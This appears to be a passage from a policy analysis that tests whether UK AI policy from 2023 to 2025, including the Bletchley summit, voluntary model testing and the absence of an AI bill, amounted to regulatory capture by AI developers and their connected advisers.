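1. policy changed, or ministers abandoned a change they would otherwise have made;
2. developers gained from this;
3. somebody with a tie to them helped bring it about;
4. no other cause explains the decision better.

A decision that passed would show informal influence. To call it capture, the critic would also have to show that the public lost and that the companies had sought the result. The order of events rules out some explanations:

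| Date in 2023 | Event | Hogarth and Clifford at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Clifford chairs ARIA; Hogarth is an investor |
| 29 March | White Paper on AI regulation; ministers mention a taskforce | Unchanged |
| 24 April | £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce | Clifford is advising on its design |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Hogarth has not yet been appointed |
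| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety | Hogarth starts within a week |
| 12 June | Three developers promise access to their models | Hogarth starts on this day or two days later |
| 10 August | Ministers name the summit representatives | Clifford shares the role with Jonathan Black |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit; agreement on voluntary testing | Both are in post |
| 7 November | King's Speech contains no AI bill | Clifford has three days left in his summit role |

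### The turn towards extreme risks

The White Paper presented AI mainly as an opportunity, but by the autumn ministers were talking mostly about safety. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, acknowledged the shift to the Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November, though he said it was more in tone than in substance. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, also thought the government's work had stayed balanced.

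Government spending only partly supports them. According to *Large language models and generative AI*, the Lords committee's report, the government was still paying for university research, AI fellowships and help for businesses that wanted to adopt AI. But its competition for ways to make AI fairer was worth £400,000, while the AI Safety Institute expected about £400 million by the end of the decade.

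It is much less clear that developers gained. Copyright is a good test of whether talk of catastrophe distracted ministers from present problems, because developers had a lot of money at stake. Officials were running talks between developers and copyright owners throughout this period, and had hoped to agree a code by the end of the year. Camrose said both sides had asked for more time. The delay suited developers, who could keep training models in the meantime, but there is no sign that the summit caused the delay.

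Clifford was advising ministers before the government turned towards safety, so he could have influenced that change. However, the April plan for the Taskforce, which he helped to design, was not mainly about safety, and Hogarth had no official post until June. The companies' leaders had a more direct route to influence than either man, because they spoke to Sunak themselves at the meeting on 24 May. Downing Street's account of the meeting included "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.

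Sunak had many other reasons to change course. ChatGPT had made AI famous over the winter, and GPT-4 came out two weeks before the White Paper, too late to affect it much. Bengio and others called for a pause in March. Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, left Google in May and began warning the public about the technology. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead the world on some part of AI, and no other country had yet held a summit on AI safety. Lizzie Greenhalgh, a DSIT official, told the Lords that advice from the AI Council, an older advisory body with a wider remit, had helped bring about the Taskforce.

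The turn would therefore probably have happened without Hogarth or Clifford. Hogarth strengthened it afterwards by arguing that national security risks had to come before the opportunities. He used his influence openly, and ministers had hired him to give this sort of advice.

The government also closed two other sources of advice, disbanding the AI Council in July and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September. Camrose said that their members' terms had ended and that bodies built around quarterly meetings were too slow. He also said officials could still consult former council members. But advisers who are consulted only when officials want help have less chance to object than a standing council does, so the closures made groupthink more likely.

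### The summit's agenda

There is a stronger case that people with ties influenced the summit. Sunak had chosen safety as its theme by 7 June, but the government settled the detailed scope in September, when Clifford was helping to run the preparations. The scope focused on the most capable models and the risks that people would misuse them or lose control of them. The Taskforce supplied the demonstrations, and Christiano and Bengio commented on the government's discussion paper.

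Developers stood to gain from this agenda. Their leaders sat beside heads of government, and discussion focused mostly on models the companies had not yet released instead of complaints about those already on sale. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, told the Lords that large technology companies had largely shaped the summit's narrow view of risk. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had served on the AI Council, said the government had gone into a "tunnel" of safety and security risks.

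But the agenda also put burdens on the companies. Ministers asked them to hand over their safety policies, and the summit ended with an agreement to let governments test their next models. A company that controlled the agenda would probably have asked for something easier, such as a general statement about responsible innovation.

Diplomacy explains much of the narrow focus. The organisers had less than five months and wanted both the United States and China to sign a declaration. Governments disagreed about whether bias was a safety issue, but none of them wanted terrorists to get help with biological weapons. The EU was already writing a law on everyday uses of AI, so a summit on the same subject would have added little.

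Still, a different group of advisers would quite likely have produced a broader agenda. If Hall had been a summit representative, jobs and skills might have had their own session. The advisers' influence seems to have come from what they knew and believed, and there is little evidence that companies directed it. Companies' comments on drafts of the agenda could change that judgement. Camrose said ministers had held 100 meetings and other "engagements" before the summit, but did not say how many were with developers.

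### Reliance on voluntary testing

The second part of the test is easy to meet, because a promise that a company can withdraw is better for it than a legal duty. The Lords committee thought it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms, and recommended compulsory safety tests for high-risk models.

Camrose defended the voluntary scheme by arguing that officials could try out and improve tests before writing a law. He said that nobody yet had the evidence for good legislation on frontier AI, and that cooperation "brings the industry with us". Greenhalgh added that the Institute could start work immediately, while legislation would take time.

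This defence is partly circular, because officials needed evidence to justify a law and needed the companies' consent to collect it. A developer could therefore delay a law by giving them too little access. Camrose partly answered this by saying that if a company refused the government's safety suggestions without breaking any existing rule, the refusal would itself be evidence for regulation. He did not say how serious a refusal would have to be.

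The case for influence is weakest on the role of people with ties. Hogarth arrived too late to negotiate the first promise of access, and the White House obtained similar commitments by July without him or Clifford. The American comparison suggests that Britain would have chosen voluntary testing whoever was advising Sunak, but it does not clear the companies, because American policymaking also had industry ties.

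If a tie made a difference, it more likely affected the terms of access, such as how long testers had with a model or which safeguards a company would switch off for them. Clifford was closely involved in negotiating access, and a friendly negotiator could have conceded a lot in details that few ministers would read. There is no evidence that he did, and he secured terms that protected the testers' questions, which is slight evidence that he did not.

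### No AI bill in the King's Speech

In August 2023, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged ministers to include a narrow AI bill in the King's Speech, which lists the laws the government plans for the coming session of Parliament. Ministers did not include one, and developers faced no new legal duties.

This decision fails the first part of the test, because policy did not change. Before Hogarth or Clifford had any role in the Taskforce, ministers had chosen in the White Paper to rely on existing regulators and a set of principles without legal force. They expected to legislate later to make regulators take account of the principles. Sunak repeated in October that Britain would not rush to regulate. He also had limited time for a complicated bill, with an election due in little more than a year.

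Businesses liked the White Paper's approach. The Startup Coalition, whose board by 2025 included the chief operating officer of Clifford's firm, welcomed it in evidence to the Lords. This links Clifford's business interests to light regulation, but the coalition made its case openly and after ministers had decided.

A critic could reply that the lack of change needs explaining. Ministers spent months warning about catastrophe, and a law would have been the natural next step. On this view, the Taskforce helped developers just by existing, because ministers could point to it whenever someone asked what they were doing.

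A famous precedent for this worry is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the first federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the regulator satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one interested person expected, not how the regulator behaved.

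The Taskforce probably made it easier for ministers to delay legislation. Greenhalgh came close to saying so when she contrasted the Institute's immediate work with the slow pace of legislation. But this effect did not depend on anyone's shares or previous job, since a testing body run entirely by career civil servants would have given ministers the same excuse. Camrose expected that binding requirements would "inevitably" come at some point, but gave no date.

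### The Lords committee's warning

In February 2024 the Lords committee concluded in *Large language models and generative AI* that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". It did not find that capture had happened, and it saw no suggestion that Hogarth's investments had affected policy. It worried about lobbying, about officials who know too little and rely on a small group of private experts, and about groupthink. Any of these could produce rules that favour a few companies, for example by making it harder for new ones to enter the market.

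Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, warned the committee of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, said governments must not let large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of speculative risks. The committee also cited the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, which feared that dominant companies would use their wealth to influence regulation.

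The committee supported its statement that concern was mounting by citing Lawrence and written evidence from three organisations: Andreessen Horowitz, the software company Nquiring Minds and OpenUK, which represents the open technology industry. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, which could lose money if safety rules favoured larger rivals. Wei and colleagues list all three organisations among their examples of accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser. The accusations could still be right, but they are weaker evidence of a growing problem than accusations from neutral parties would be.

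The committee recommended several safeguards for DSIT and the regulators:

- Measure how new policies and standards affect competition.
- Build outside criticism and "red teaming" into policymaking, which means asking people to attack a proposal as an opponent would.
- Train officials so that they depend less on outside experts.
- Publish proposed technical standards and benchmarks for consultation.

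Red teaming would have suited the decisions of 2023. Before ministers announced voluntary testing, an official outside the negotiations could have argued for a law instead and required the summit team to respond. Consultation on standards matters especially for the Institute, because its tests might one day become the legal standard.

These measures address groupthink better than rules on shareholdings do, because they apply even when nobody has a private interest. But their effectiveness depends on who does the challenging. The committee also wanted more secondments from industry, universities and civil society, and asked for ethicists and social scientists among the Institute's advisers. If most of the secondees came from developers, the red team could share the assumptions it was supposed to challenge.

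Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, had asked Camrose in November how he would avoid capture. He replied that the government would "not have done a good job" if the companies that succeeded in AI were simply those that had succeeded before. He said large companies had dominated the Bletchley guest list because they were closest to building frontier models, and he promised to help smaller ones with skills, computing power and public trust in AI.

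Camrose's answer was about competition. A department can help start-ups and still let a few developers decide how it tests their models. He described no procedure for challenging advice from industry, and the committee noted in its report that he had not suggested any stronger safeguards.

### The charge against later governments

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. More than two years later, Anthropic could still release Mythos 5.1 without a British test. Clifford advised Starmer for much of that time, and Hogarth continued to chair the Institute. Critics of the original arrangement could reasonably say this supports their case, because the advisers and the voluntary system stayed in place after the government changed.

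But Labour had other reasons to delay an AI bill. It wanted economic growth and investment from AI companies, and after January 2025 it had to deal with an American administration that opposed strict AI rules. Clifford worked on growth for Starmer at Labour's request. His later job at Anthropic makes the ties look worse, but it does not show that he argued against a bill.

Newer criticism covers the industry as a whole. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of what they consider capture mechanisms, and urged policymakers and the public to treat the problem as an emergency. The most common kinds were trying to shape public debate and avoiding existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, or interpreting them in disputed ways. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*,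 the team also found former policymakers who had gone on to advise or work for major AI companies, a description that fits both Sunak and Clifford.

The number of capture mechanisms does not show how many government decisions changed. Zeerak Talat, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of big tobacco and big pharma* that they could not draw a causal link between attempts at corporate capture and citizens' loss of power, though Talat thought the attempts hinted at that loss.

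In 2023, critics complained that companies were encouraging fear of extinction. Birhane and colleagues most often found companies and governments arguing instead that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. Companies may use whichever argument suits the government of the day. If so, Britain's change of emphasis from safety in 2023 to growth in 2025 reflects what each prime minister wanted more than which advisers he had.
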